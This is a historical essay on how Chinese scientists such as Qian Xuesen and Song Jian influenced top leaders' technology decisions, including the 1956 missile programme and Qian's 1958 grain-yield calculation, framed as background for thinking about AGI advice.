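# How Chinese scientists have shaped top leaders' beliefs about technology, and what this suggests about AGI

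## How a scientist's belief can reach a Chinese leader, and how to tell whether it did

Since the People's Republic of China was founded in 1949, its leaders have taken advice from scientists on matters ranging from nuclear weapons to how many children a couple may have. Historians credit a few of these scientists with changing what the top leaders (the paramount leader and the members of the Communist Party's Politburo) believed about a technology or about what a technical method could do for the country. Some of China's leading AI researchers have written for years about the dangers and other aspects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any of these researchers' views have reached the top leaders.

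Two men dominate the history. Qian Xuesen (1911–2009) was an aerodynamicist at the California Institute of Technology who left the United States for China in 1955, after five years of FBI investigation, and became the chief architect of China's missile programme. He advised Mao Zedong and later promoted systems engineering, a method for planning a large project as a whole, with a central design office coordinating its parts. Song Jian was a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialised in cybernetics, the study of how feedback steers systems. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) recounts how he rose with Qian's backing. Between 1978 and 1980, Song applied the mathematics of cybernetics to China's population and argued for what became the one-child policy.

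### Who decides

China is a party-state, in which the party leader at every level outranks their government counterpart. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes a party hierarchy that narrows from a Central Committee of 205 full members to a Politburo of 23, drawn from it, and then to a Politburo Standing Committee of seven, the highest decision-making body. The State Council, a cabinet under the premier, runs the government. "Paramount leader" is an informal term for the person who makes the final decisions in practice. Mao held that position until his death in 1976. Deng Xiaoping took it soon afterwards without ever heading the party, and Xi Jinping holds it today.

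A scientist who wants to change national policy therefore has an audience of one to about two dozen people. For most of the country's history, few of these leaders could check a technical claim themselves. Mao admitted as much in 1956, when he called the party's leadership "a political central committee, not a scientific central committee" (quoted in the historian Zuoyue Wang's *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*, 2010).

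### Five routes to the top

The most direct route is meeting the leader in person, which is rarer than the legends suggest. Geppert (2025), in *The Celebrification of Qian Xuesen*, counts six or more reported meetings between Qian and Mao over 21 years. If that count is roughly right, the country's most favoured scientist saw Mao about once every three or four years.

More often, scientists write, either in a letter to a leader or through the system of "internal references". ChinaFile's *Advising Chinese Leaders* describes these as reports exclusively for high-ranking officials, with financial and other rewards for successful authors. From 1980, a rural development research group that included children of well-placed officials had its reports delivered to central leaders' desks, according to The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*. Submitting reports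 has since become competitive. The Central Committee's General Office ranks local party committees on the reports they send up, and a low rank can damage a local leader's career, as Melbourne Asia Review found from interviews. With so many people rewarded or pressured to produce advice, a report's submission is weak evidence that any top leader took it in.

A scientist without such access needs a senior official or general as a sponsor, to take the proposal to the top leaders and defend it. The weapons scientists of the 1950s had Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who, according to Zuoyue Wang, ran science policy for both the party and the government and headed the nuclear weapons project. Sponsorship makes it harder to show that a scientist influenced a leader, because the leader may trust the sponsor and never weigh the science.

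Lectures are the most visible route. According to Chiculture's *Collective Learning at the Political Bureau*, the party's Secretariat invited scientists in 1980 to teach leaders about energy, population, computing and other fields, and the nuclear physicist Qian Sanqiang (not Qian Xuesen) gave the first talk. *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (Gore 2020) describes the regular study sessions the Politburo has held since December 2002. An invited expert speaks for about 80 minutes, half an hour of questions follows, and the general secretary closes with ten minutes of remarks. Preparation can take months. The party's Central Policy Research Office manages the topics and, Gore presumes, vets the lecturers and their texts.

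An expert at a study session thus speaks on a subject the leadership has already chosen, probably in words a party office has already approved. This makes it hard to deliver an unwelcome belief, although the questions leave some room to do so. When Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations, lectured in 2004, the general secretary Hu Jintao asked the first question and later pursued it with him alone. Scholars gave every lecture in Hu's first term, but in Xi's first term he invited 35 non-scholars and held some sessions with no lecturer. Gore concludes that the sessions now serve more to signal policy than to teach. The Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) covers four sessions from 2025. Only one of the four lecturers was a scientist, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, who spoke on AI.

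Finally, a scientist can take office. *China's new scientists* (Yu, 2023) reports that five of the 24 people named to the Politburo in October 2022 were scientists or engineers by background, and that Qian Xuesen had helped to groom two of them, the rocket scientists Ma Xingrui and Yuan Jiajun. Yu stresses that they rose through loyalty to Xi as well as expertise. Members of the two national academies of science and engineering held 15 Central Committee seats in 2012 and 30 in 2022, but none sits in the Politburo, according to The Star's *Why leading Chinese scientists are rising to the top* (2026). A former spacecraft engineer who has spent a decade governing provinces can probably follow a technical briefing better than Mao could, but he may not pass on his former colleagues' current opinions to other leaders.

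### Three kinds of influence

When a leader does what a scientist advised, one of three things may have happened. The scientist may have convinced the leader of something the scientist believed (transmission). The leader may already have wanted a weapon, a policy or a result (prior demand), and the scientist supplied a way to get it. Or the leader may have already decided everything and used the scientist's reputation to win over colleagues and the public.

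Suppose a hydrologist writes to a leader in March, warning that a northern city will exhaust its groundwater within twenty years. In June the leader receives her, and a newspaper prints a photograph of the meeting. In September the Politburo approves a canal. The leader may have thought the city's water was safe until he read the letter. He may have worried about it for years but lacked a workable route until she drew one for him. Or he may have promised the canal to a provincial ally the previous winter and wanted a respected name attached to it. In each case the public record would show the same letter, photograph and canal, and some years later a biography would credit the letter for the canal.

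Real cases mix the three. On 15 January 1955 Qian Sanqiang and the geologist Li Siguang explained atomic energy to China's leaders, with samples from a newly discovered uranium mine on hand, and at the end Mao announced that the country would go ahead with a nuclear programme. Zuoyue Wang shows that Mao had asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for help with a bomb three months earlier and been refused, so the scientists did not persuade him that China needed the weapon. They did convince him that China had uranium, since he opened his remarks with the words "We now know that our country has uranium mines". A scientist may change a leader's view of what is possible without changing his view of what is desirable, and claims about influence often fail to distinguish the two.

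The strongest scholarly claims for scientists' power go further, holding that scientists changed leaders' goals as well as serving them. Evan Feigenbaum, a political scientist, argues in *China's Techno-Warriors* that over the communist era a distinctly military approach to development became embedded in the leaders' ideology as well as in their policies. In the subtitle of his earlier article, *Who's Behind China's High-Technology 'Revolution'?* (1999), he credits "bomb makers" with having remade Beijing's priorities. But the leaders of Mao's and Deng's generation had spent some two decades at war, and might have favoured a military approach to development without any scientist's help. Zuoyue Wang's history also suggests that scientists were more dependent on the state than these claims imply. Their standing in 1956 rested on their usefulness to the state, which could withdraw that standing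 at will and soon did.

Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist, makes a stronger claim about a shorter period. According to her publisher's summary of *Just One Child*, a handful of aerospace engineers "hijacked the population policymaking process" between 1978 and 1980. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she writes that Song Jian persuaded China's leaders that his solution was "the only way out", which would be transmission in the full sense. But she also writes that the turn to "scientific" decision-making broke a political logjam and so allowed the leaders to adopt a strong policy. They may already have wanted such a policy, in which case Song gave them a means of adopting it, or an authority that silenced objections. Both readings can be partly true of the same leaders at the same time.

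### Five tests

Five questions help to separate the possibilities.

1. Did the advice precede the decision? A leader cannot have taken a belief from advice that arrived later. The converse is much weaker, because the date of a formal decision is a poor guide to when the leader made up his mind. The uranium briefing came before Mao's announcement and after his wish for a bomb.

2. Did the leader say what persuaded him? A remark in a closed meeting, made at the time, is the best evidence there is. Public tributes count for less, since a leader who wants to borrow a scientist's authority will also praise the scientist.

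3. Did rival experts get a hearing? If a leader heard competing views and chose one, the argument probably did some of the work. If only one scientist reached him, access or a sponsor may explain the result. Where officials silenced critics once the leader's preference was known, the expertise was probably there for show.

4. Would the decision probably have come anyway? Much depends on how narrowly one defines the decision. China had campaigned for later marriage and fewer births throughout the 1970s, as *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* notes, so some limit on births hardly needed Song Jian, whereas a limit of exactly one child might have.

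5. Did the belief outlast the adviser's access? Someone who has really come to believe a thing goes on acting on it after the adviser dies, retires or falls from favour. The survival of a policy is not enough, because a bureaucracy can enforce a rule for decades after the reasons for it have lost their hold.

Timing can only rule out that a scientist's belief reached a leader. The leader's own words and the persistence of the belief are the most direct evidence, but also the hardest to document.

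### The limits of the evidence

The party keeps its archives on high-level decisions largely closed. For study sessions, the state news agency Xinhua publishes the topic, the lecturer and some of the general secretary's remarks, but never the discussion, as Gore notes. The full text of Xi's speech at a November 2015 session appeared only in August 2020. Other bodies disclose even less. According to Feng, in *China's top science and technology advisory commission emerges from the dark*, the Politburo has asked a national science and technology advisory commission to forecast technological trends, but the government has not revealed who sits on it or how it works. So for recent decisions, researchers usually can't see the conversation that would show whether a scientist's belief reached a leader.

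Without better sources, historians rely on participants' accounts. Greenhalgh described the origins of the one-child policy as obscure in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), and told Marketplace (2010) that they were "black-boxed" in China. She drew on many insiders' accounts of elite politics. Insiders know things that no document records, but they also have a stake in the story. Zhang Li, an education official who lectured to the Politburo in 2006, believed that his talk had affected policy, because subsidies for poor rural students rose afterwards. He may be right, but the leaders had put education reform on the agenda before he spoke.

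Another problem with the record on Qian Xuesen is that the state built him into a hero. In *The Making of an Intellectual Hero*, the historian Ning Wang (2011) concluded that the party's real reasons for honouring Qian between 1991 and 2001 were his political loyalty and its need for a model intellectual, and that unofficial biographies rely heavily on the official version. Geppert traces one anecdote through these books. In a classmate's memoir, the boy Qian folds paper aeroplanes that outfly the others. By 2013, the story has him explaining the mechanics of flight to his class. Qian himself called the title "father of missiles" unscientific. Gregory Kulacki and Jeffrey Lewis found a more mixed picture of him in Chinese historical accounts. In a monograph that Lewis quotes on his blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), they describe Qian as above all a "cheerleader" for spaceflight, whose enthusiasm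 may at times have set the programme back.

Even the scientist's own belief can be uncertain, and he cannot pass on a belief he does not hold. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* says that prudent living experts avoid contradicting party guidelines, and some repeat a message on instruction, but that they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet taken a position. An expert's statements from before the official line formed are therefore better evidence of his beliefs than his later ones.

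Records of successful advice also survive better than records of failed advice. The party's Propaganda Department paid for a museum in Shanghai about Qian, which holds some 76,000 items. A scientist whose internal report no leader acted on gets no reward and seldom a biographer, and the report itself is secret. Counting only the remembered cases would therefore overstate scientists' power, so the proposals that leaders refused, where records survive, deserve as much attention as the ones they accepted.

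## The decision to build missiles in 1956

In January 1955, almost nine months before Qian Xuesen reached China, the country's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb. In the spring of 1956, about five months after he arrived, they decided to build missiles. Because one decision came before his arrival and the other after, we can partly separate what the leaders already wanted from what they got from him.

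### The bomb before Qian

Mao's interest in the bomb went back at least to his first visit to Moscow, in the winter of 1949–50. *Asymmetric catch-up in strategic battlefields* (Jiao and Sun, 2025) quotes the memoirs of Mao's secretary Ye Zilong, who recalled that Mao saw a film of a Soviet atomic explosion there and remarked that China could make some bombs too. Ye published his memoirs half a century later, so a record from 1954 is firmer evidence. On 18 October that year, Mao told the National Defence Commission that atomic weapons had changed strategy, tactics and equipment, and that China's leaders understood nothing about them.

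By 1956, according to Zuoyue Wang, President Eisenhower had twice threatened China with nuclear weapons, first in 1953 to force an end to the Korean War, and again in 1954 after Mao ordered the shelling of Jinmen and Mazu, Nationalist-held islands off the coast. *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Wilson Lewis and Xue Litai, also traces the decision to American threats. Khrushchev refused Mao's request for help and called a Chinese bomb a waste, since the Soviet nuclear umbrella was enough for the whole socialist camp.

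Chinese scientists had meanwhile begun to prepare. Qian Sanqiang, who had trained in the Joliot-Curies' laboratories in Paris, directed the Academy of Sciences' nuclear physics institute, and in 1953 he urged the state to develop atomic energy. The Ministry of Geology opened an office to look for uranium in February 1954, and its prospectors found some in Guangxi that October. On 14 January 1955 Premier Zhou Enlai questioned Qian Sanqiang and Li Siguang about uranium deposits, reactors and the principles of the bomb. The next day the two scientists briefed Mao and the rest of the leadership.

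Mao's closing remarks, as Wang quotes them, are all about feasibility. He listed the uranium, the people China had trained and the start it had made in research, and he blamed the long neglect of the matter on other business. He added, "Now, with the Soviet assistance, we should make it work." In April 1956 he said he wanted the bomb because other countries would bully China without it.

### From Harbin to the Fifth Academy

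The Chinese government bargained for Qian Xuesen before he had given it any advice. Science and Technology Daily (2015) reports that Zhou had his negotiator at the Geneva talks with the United States use a letter in which Qian asked for help getting home. It also reports that China released eleven captured American airmen on 31 July 1955 as a sign of goodwill. Qian received permission to leave on 5 August, and he reached Hong Kong on 8 October and Beijing on 28 October. According to an official history cited in Erickson's *China's space development history* (2014), Zhou later said that winning Qian back had alone made years of talks worthwhile.

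Qian then toured the north-east at Zhou's suggestion. Li (2010), in *钱学森与中国航天工程的开创* ("Qian Xuesen and the founding of China's space engineering"), says the trip was to prepare for a new Institute of Mechanics. But at Harbin Qian also talked with General Chen Geng, president of the army's Military Engineering Institute. In late December he met two higher-ranking men, Marshal Chen Yi and the defence minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, who sat in the Politburo. Erickson reports that Qian advised Peng on short-range guided missiles and missile research. On 30 December General Wan Yi, Qian and others sent a report on rocket weapons to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces.

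Three weeks later, in a speech that Erickson quotes, Peng told the commission that China needed rockets for air defence and for launching at sea. He said China would build them alone if Moscow refused to help.

On 17 February 1956, Qian submitted his own plan, titled "Suggestions on Setting up Our Country's National Defense and Aviation Industry", in which "aviation" included rockets and missiles. According to *Qian Xuesen and development and testing of Chinese missile nuclear weapons* (Jiang, 2025), Qian proposed a leading body, research institutes, design institutes and factories. The missile organisation would do the research and testing that particular designs required, while the Academy of Sciences could take on longer-term, basic work. He wanted China to advance all of this together, but to focus first on production, then add design, then research, and to seek Soviet help throughout.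 The final aim was to be able to develop every type of missile independently.

Zhou chaired a meeting on the proposal on 14 March, and the leadership decided to create a missile industry. It set up an Aviation Industry Commission under Marshal Nie Rongzhen to organise the work. Nie submitted his own ideas for a missile research programme, and on 26 May Zhou told the Central Military Commission that China could not wait until everything was ready. Three days later, Nie and the heads of 33 agencies agreed to transfer 30 leading specialists and more than a hundred new graduates. Chen Geng promised to release any specialists the planners named from his institute, plus a few others.

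The Fifth Academy of the Ministry of Defence, China's missile research body, opened on 8 October 1956 with Qian as its director, a year to the day after he reached Hong Kong. Its ten research sections covered overall design, aerodynamics, engines, control and other subjects. According to Jiang, it began with no existing missile technology to build on.

### The bargaining over the twelve-year plan

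In the same months, Qian was helping to write the national science and technology plan for 1956 to 1967. *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War* (Zuoyue Wang, 2015) shows that the plan came out of bargaining among the leaders, and between them and scientists whom many of them distrusted. Chinese accounts usually present it as the work of a united and far-sighted leadership.

V. A. Kovda, a Soviet soil scientist who advised the Academy of Sciences, made the first proposal for national planning of research in January 1955, and the Politburo discussed his report that April. Although Kovda had not mentioned defence, Wang believes the leaders took up the idea mainly because they had just decided to build the bomb.

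Mao and Zhou supported the plan for different reasons. In January 1956 Zhou declared that most intellectuals already belonged to the working class. Mao did not go that far, but he told party veterans who thought intellectuals unnecessary that China could not carry out a technological revolution without them. Mao also wanted the economy to grow faster than Zhou thought wise. Faster growth required scientists, and Zhou saw Mao's optimism as a chance to restore their political standing. The agreement between the two men broke down in 1957, when Mao launched the Anti-Rightist campaign against intellectuals who had criticised the party.

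About a thousand scientists suggested problems for the plan to address, and some 600 specialists then lived in a Beijing hotel for four or five months to turn the suggestions into a single document. Qian headed the group in charge of the overall draft. He had done similar work in 1945–46, when he helped the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán write *Toward New Horizons*, a set of reports on future military technology for the American air force. Qian drafted the Chinese plan's sections on aircraft and missiles and lectured the other scientists on power generation and communications.

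The scientists did not get everything they wanted. Many feared for basic research, and some proposed adding "lay a solid foundation" to the plan's slogan. The officials in charge rejected the phrase as too diffuse and chose research topics by their use to the state, although Zhou later added a task on theoretical problems. Rockets and jet propulsion became task 37 of an eventual 57. The bomb, the missiles and four supporting technologies (radio electronics, automation, semiconductors and computers) received emergency priority. The physicist He Zuoxiu, whom Jiang quotes, thought Qian had played a decisive part in choosing the four supporting technologies.

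Many experts besides Qian influenced the plan. More than a dozen Soviet specialists spent weeks reviewing the draft in Beijing in the spring of 1956, and about 700 more reviewed it in the Soviet Union the following year. The Academy's Soviet adviser, Boris Lazarenko, had already been pressing Chinese scientists to adopt crash projects instead of building up slowly from first principles. So the general idea of rushing a few advanced technologies had Soviet backing regardless of what Qian said. Historians attribute only the priority of missiles over aircraft to him personally.

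### Missiles before aircraft

In 1956 Qian argued that China should build guided missiles before aeroplanes, though most people would have expected a poor country to start with aeroplanes. According to Wang, he won the planners' debate by showing that missiles would be quicker and easier to make, because a missile flies only once and so makes lower demands on its materials than an aircraft, which must fly repeatedly.

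A missile can be easier to build than a jet aircraft, partly because its engine does not have to last as long. The turbine blades of a jet engine spin in hot gas for many hours, and hot metal under load slowly stretches and cracks. Even a jet engine with a service life of only a hundred hours has to run about five thousand times as long as the engine of an early ballistic missile such as the German V-2, which burned for little more than a minute. A country that cannot yet make durable alloys may therefore still be able to make a missile engine. A missile also needs no pilot, so its designers can leave out the cockpit and escape system, the air force does not have to spend years training a crew, and a test can fail without killing anyone.

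This argument has several weaknesses. A pilot can find the way and correct errors in flight, whereas a missile needs instruments that do both automatically, and Erickson notes that electronics was one of the fields in which Chinese industry lagged. Engineers can take apart a faulty aircraft after it lands, but each missile test destroys the missile. An aircraft can also return with another load of bombs, while a missile can be used only once, so an expensive and inaccurate missile makes sense mainly if it carries a nuclear warhead. The case for missiles therefore depended on the leaders' decision in January 1955 to develop nuclear weapons.

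China's first missile of its own design, the Dongfeng-2, exposed some of these difficulties. It failed on its first flight, on 21 March 1962. Jiang attributes the failure to a weak engine structure and to the designers not having thought through the missile as a whole. They took 27 months to fix these problems, and the Fifth Academy required 17 kinds of ground test before the next launch. By 1965 the missile industry was also using more than 10,000 different items of material.

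Aircraft were also quicker to produce at first. Chinese factories built 17 J-5 jet fighters, copies of the Soviet MiG-17, in 1956, then 142 in 1957 and 429 in 1958. China did not fly its first copy of a Soviet missile until November 1960. An aircraft dropped a Chinese atomic bomb in May 1965, and 17 months later, on 27 October 1966, a Chinese missile carried a live nuclear warhead for the first time, flying 894 kilometres. These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Qian, because Soviet help with aircraft factories had started years earlier and because copying a fighter does not prove that a country can design one.

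Missiles had a stronger advantage in range. Erickson points out that the H-6, the bomber China first intended for its nuclear weapons, could not reach Moscow or Washington from anywhere in China. China test-flew an intercontinental missile in 1971 and deployed it in 1981, 25 years after Qian's proposal, but it had no aircraft that could reach the same targets.

The missiles' later success does not show that they were easier to build than aircraft, because the leaders gave missiles more support. Giving missiles priority held back aircraft production, Erickson argues, and the aviation industry had fewer protectors during the political campaigns of the following decades. Even the United States had not shifted as far toward missiles as Qian proposed. Phillips reported in *USAF Will Spend 20 Per Cent of Funds For Missiles* that missiles took less than 1 per cent of the American air force's aircraft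 procurement money in 1951 and 12 per cent in fiscal 1956. This rapid rise supports Qian's view that missiles were becoming more important, but the Americans already had bombers and could afford both.

Qian was right about materials and range, but too optimistic about how easy missiles would be to build. Neither Mao nor Zhou could have worked this out for himself. If they adopted Qian's ranking, they did so largely on trust, and his American career was probably as important as his reasoning in earning it.

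### The dispute of 1961

The missile and bomb programmes faced their most serious domestic challenge five years later, when officials disagreed over whether China could still afford strategic weapons. Mao's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, had ended in famine, and the last Soviet advisers had left in August 1960.

According to Jiao and Sun, the departments that ran the defence industry wanted to suspend work on nuclear weapons and make conventional ones, while leaders responsible for the economy wanted to wait until it had recovered somewhat. The defence research departments replied that nothing harms research more than giving up halfway. The two sides debated this in the summer of 1961 at a defence industry conference at Beidaihe, the leaders' seaside resort. Li Xuge, who later commanded China's missile forces, recalled that the opponents of continuing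 had a case, since the economy was in ruins and problems were piling up.

Nie Rongzhen led the defence of the programmes. According to Zuoyue Wang, he argued that they would give China a deterrent and also improve its conventional weapons, which were the other side's concern. On 20 August he sent Mao a report, urging in its title that work on the bomb and missiles continue. Mao, Zhou and Chen Yi all supported it. Zhou reasoned that only a country with its own missiles and nuclear weapons could stop an enemy from using them. Chen, by then foreign minister, said the following year that China should make advanced weapons "even with the last penny".

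The scientists' role is less clear. Jiao and Sun name none who spoke in the dispute, and Qian does not appear in their account of it. But scientists and engineers did provide the technical basis for a forecast that Nie's side needed. In May 1961 the ministry in charge of the bomb reported that it could aim for a test in 1964. General Zhang Aiping inspected the factories and laboratories that October and reached the same conclusion, provided that the basic conditions for research were secure. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The forecast's accuracy does not prove that it persuaded anyone in 1961, but if there had been no credible date, the programmes' opponents could have called the project endless.

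Nie also protected the scientists. In July 1961 the party issued his Fourteen Points, instructing officials to trust scientists politically and guaranteeing scientists five days of research in a six-day working week. Nie's position depended on these programmes, so he was not a neutral judge of their value.

The top leaders may never have been in much doubt. When news of the Soviet withdrawal reached Beidaihe in 1960, Mao said that China must make up its mind to develop advanced technology, and that it was excellent that Khrushchev would not provide it, since the debt would have been hard to repay. The Central Committee ordered stronger support for the atomic industry on 16 July 1961, five weeks before Nie's report. The report probably secured a decision that Mao already favoured but some ministries opposed.

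### How much was Qian's doing

Zuoyue Wang writes that the government launched the missile programme "in large part" because of Qian's return. Qian's former subordinate Li Jin went further when he spoke to Iris Chang for her biography, *Thread of the Silkworm* (1995). "They listened to him. He got us the funding," he said of Qian's dealings with Mao and Zhou, in a passage that Erickson quotes. Li Jin was loyal to Qian and was speaking decades later. Chang's own list of Qian's contributions to the programme, which Erickson also quotes, is more modest. She credits him with driving his staff, introducing them to key theory, improving management and setting the technical direction, which all concern running the programme rather than the decision to start it.

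The timing is consistent with Qian having persuaded the leadership. He talked to Peng in December 1955, Peng called for rockets in January, and the leadership acted on Qian's proposal within four weeks of receiving it. But Li adds that Zhou encouraged and supported Qian in drafting the proposal. Zhou had probably already decided by then that he wanted rockets. Peng had commanded Chinese troops under American air attack in Korea, so he would have wanted better air defence without a scientist's persuasion.

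No leader is on record as explaining why he chose missiles, but some of Mao's remarks from 1956, which Zuoyue Wang quotes for other purposes, hint that Qian influenced him. In January, Mao's example of modern war was supersonic aircraft that could climb to 18,000 metres. In April he promised more aircraft and artillery, and atomic bombs. By November Zhou was passing on Mao's instruction to slow the defence industry in general but press ahead with "the atomic bomb, missiles, remote control, and long-range airplanes". Mao seems to have added missiles to his list during the months when Qian was making the case for them. Still, three remarks from selectively published records are thin evidence. Mao also had not fully accepted Qian's ranking, since the November list still included long-range aircraft.

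The planners did consider aircraft, which strengthens the case that Qian's argument had some effect. But Wang gives no date for that debate. The group that drafted the plan worked through the first half of 1956, while the leadership decided to create a missile industry on 14 March. So Qian may have persuaded his fellow planners after Zhou had already committed to missiles.

American nuclear threats explain China's decision to build the bomb much better than its decision to build missiles, because they gave China a reason to want some means of delivering a bomb but no reason to choose a rocket over a bomber. Even for the bomb, Wang argues that national prestige was an important motive alongside security. The threats also created little urgency. In January 1956 Mao thought that peace might last ten years or so. A leader who expects to have that long can choose a weapon that will take a decade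 to develop, so Mao's calm may have helped Qian's case for missiles more than fear did.

Soviet aid came too late to have caused the decision, although the hope of it may have encouraged the leaders. China asked for help with missiles in August 1956, and in September the Soviet Union agreed to provide two R-1 missiles, close copies of the V-2, along with five professors and places for 50 students. Serious help followed in October 1957, when Khrushchev needed Mao's political support. This help then influenced how China went about the work. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting of the Ministry of Defense Industry* (1957) records Soviet officials and a Chinese delegation discussing two research institutes for China, one for rockets and one for guidance equipment. Less than two months later, the Fifth Academy split into one branch for missile bodies and engines and another for control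 and guidance.

The military sponsors' influence is harder to separate from Qian's, because they needed each other. Peng, Chen Geng and Nie could put missiles on the agenda of the Central Military Commission and take engineers from other agencies, which no returned professor could have done. But they needed Qian to tell them whether China could build a missile and what to do first. Nie became more important over time. In 1956 he organised what others had approved, but in 1961 he argued the case himself, and the record contains no statement from Qian.

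China would almost certainly have built missiles without Qian. It had decided to build a bomb, both superpowers were developing rockets to carry theirs, and in the agreement of October 1957 the Soviet Union offered China missiles and promised it a sample bomb. But without Qian, the programme might well have started a year or two later, as a minor branch of the aircraft industry. He probably changed the leaders' minds, at most, about how to proceed, by convincing them that China could start on missiles at once without mastering aircraft first. The evidence for this is better for Peng and Zhou, who dealt with him directly on the subject, than for Mao.

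That belief lasted. In early 1960 the Central Military Commission gave missiles priority even over the atomic bomb, and that August the defence commissions ranked them above new aircraft. The leaders kept these priorities through the famine, the Soviet withdrawal and the failed launch of 1962. Qian never lost favour, so nobody can know whether they would have kept them if he had lost it.

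## Qian Xuesen's authority outside his field: grain yields and paranormal powers

By the summer of 1958, Qian Xuesen was among China's best-known scientists. He directed the missile academy, and according to Science and Technology Daily, he had gone to Moscow with Marshal Nie Rongzhen in September 1957 to negotiate for Soviet technology. In June 1958 he published a calculation that a field could yield about twenty times as much grain as some of the record harvests newspapers were reporting. About two decades later, he began to champion research on children who supposedly read with their ears. He was not an expert on either subject. Mao later said that the grain calculation had convinced him, and no leader is on record as saying the same about Qian's case for missiles.

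### From sunlight to grain

The article, "How Much Grain Can One Mu Yield?", came out in China Youth Daily on 16 June 1958, a month after a party congress had endorsed the Great Leap Forward. Newspapers were announcing one record harvest after another, which they called "satellites" after the Soviet Sputniks. The papers gave yields in jin (half a kilogram) per mu (a fifteenth of a hectare).

Wu Xiaobo (2009), a business writer who wanted Qian to apologise for the article, quotes its main passage. Qian supposed that plants could use 30 per cent of the solar energy falling on a mu in a year, and that a fifth of what they produced with it would be edible. He concluded that the yield would be more than twenty times "2,000-odd jin", or over 40,000 jin per mu (300 tonnes per hectare), and added that this was not empty talk.

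The passage does not give the amount of sunlight Qian started from, but his later article in the magazine *Knowledge Is Power* does. The article's title declared that 10,000 jin per mu was no problem. In it, Qian converted a year's sunlight on one mu into the weight of carbohydrate that holds the same energy, and got 940,000 jin. The table uses that figure in both calculations.

| Step | June 1958 | Later article |
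|---|---|---|
| A year's sunlight on one mu, as carbohydrate | 940,000 jin | 940,000 jin |
| Share that plants capture | 30%: 282,000 | one-sixth: about 156,000 |
| Share that is edible | one-fifth: 56,400 | one-half: 78,000 |
| Loss to cloudy weather (25%) | not counted | 58,500 |
| Growth in the warm season only (two-thirds) | not counted | 39,000 |

Between the two articles, Qian nearly halved the first share, more than doubled the second and added two discounts, but his result was still near 40,000 jin.

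Qian's argument fails mainly because it overestimates the share of sunlight that plants can capture. Leaves use visible light, which carries a little under half of the sun's energy at ground level. They need at least eight photons to turn one molecule of carbon dioxide into sugar, and the sugar stores roughly a quarter of the energy in those photons. Multiplying the two shares gives about 13 per cent, so both of Qian's figures are too high even for a perfect leaf. Real plants lose much of that 13 per cent, partly by burning their own sugar. The plant scientists Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated in 2008 that crops such as rice and wheat could turn at most 4.6 per cent of sunlight into plant matter, and the best measurements over a whole season are about half of that. In Qian's defence, the Nobel laureate Otto Warburg was still insisting in the 1950s that about four photons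 were enough, which would double the limit, although other laboratories were finding eight or more.

Using 4.6 per cent instead of one-sixth in the later calculation cuts the answer from 39,000 jin to about 10,800. That is still too high, because Qian also overestimated how much sunlight reaches the ground. His starting figure of 940,000 jin of carbohydrate holds about as much energy as reaches the top of the atmosphere over central China. Less than half of that energy reaches the ground, but he allowed for a loss of only a quarter. Correcting this as well lowers the theoretical limit to around 6,000 jin. A crop as efficient as the best ones measured would yield a little over 3,000.

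Actual harvests were much smaller. Officials in Sichuan had reported 1,000 jin of rice per mu, but when Tian Jiaying, one of Mao's secretaries, went there early in 1959, he found that the true figure was 580. His colleague Li Rui tells the story in *庐山会议实录* ("A True Record of the Lushan Conference"). Under Qian's other assumptions, a yield of 580 jin means the rice captured about 0.25% of the sunlight.

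Calculating a physical ceiling is legitimate, and Qian attached conditions to his. The biographer Iris Chang quotes him as saying that yields could keep rising given the necessary water and fertiliser and constant innovation. But a reader could easily mistake the ceiling for a forecast, especially when Qian said that it was not empty talk.

It is less clear who chose the words. Chang mentions a longer version in a popular science magazine and a shorter one in a periodical for young people, so an editor may have shortened it. This matters little for Qian's responsibility, since he later published a more detailed calculation with almost the same result. A Chinese journalist told Chang that Qian still thought the article scientifically sound decades later. Chang's account is in the last chapter of *Thread of the Silkworm*, which the 2011 Beijing edition cut to about a page. Hua Xinmin and Zuoyue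 Wang (2021) translated the missing text.

### What Mao told Li Rui

The claim that the article persuaded Mao rests largely on the account of Li Rui, a senior official in the Ministry of Water Resources and Electric Power who also served as Mao's secretary. Li doubted the Leap from early on. In July 1958 he wrote to Mao that the planned industrial growth would leave the country badly short of electricity.

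Li Rui reports two remarks in which Mao cited Qian. At a party meeting in Shanghai in April 1959, Li asked Mao why he had so readily believed in fields that yielded 10,000 jin per mu. Mao replied that he had believed it because Qian had written in a newspaper that a mu could produce tens of thousands of jin if plants used a few per cent of the sun's energy. On the night of 11 July 1959, during a leadership conference at the mountain resort of Lushan, Mao discussed the slogan "dare to think, dare to act" with Li and two officials from Hunan. He said that the mood had peaked at the congress of May 1958, and that with Qian's article and a constant stream of good news as well, he had of course begun to let his imagination run wild.

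The second remark is better attested. Li took notes at Lushan and kept the notebook when he surrendered his other diaries and letters to the party. The notebook disappeared after his arrest in 1967, and officials later found it among the papers of Chen Boda, another of Mao's secretaries. Li says he copied the main points of the July conversation from it. The Shanghai exchange appears only in a bracketed aside, which he seems to have added from memory when he wrote the book about three decades later. Li did not promise that every detail was right, but he had no obvious reason to invent a story about Qian, and the two remarks support each other.

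A bigger problem is that Mao had a motive to blame others. When he spoke that night in July 1959, he was explaining a failure. He said that his approval of the people's communes had become national policy because a reporter printed a casual answer of his, and that two colleagues had suggested publishing the target of doubling steel output. He acknowledged that "many things I must take responsibility for," but said he really could not take responsibility for some others. It was convenient to blame a famous scientist too. But his excuse could still be true, and he brought up the article in July without being prompted.

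The wording of the Shanghai remark also suggests how the article could have influenced him. Qian's two shares, 30 per cent and one-fifth, multiply to 6 per cent, so "a few per cent" fairly summarises the share of sunlight that would end up as grain. That number sounds modest, and someone who remembered only it would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on an impossible one.

### What Mao already wanted to believe

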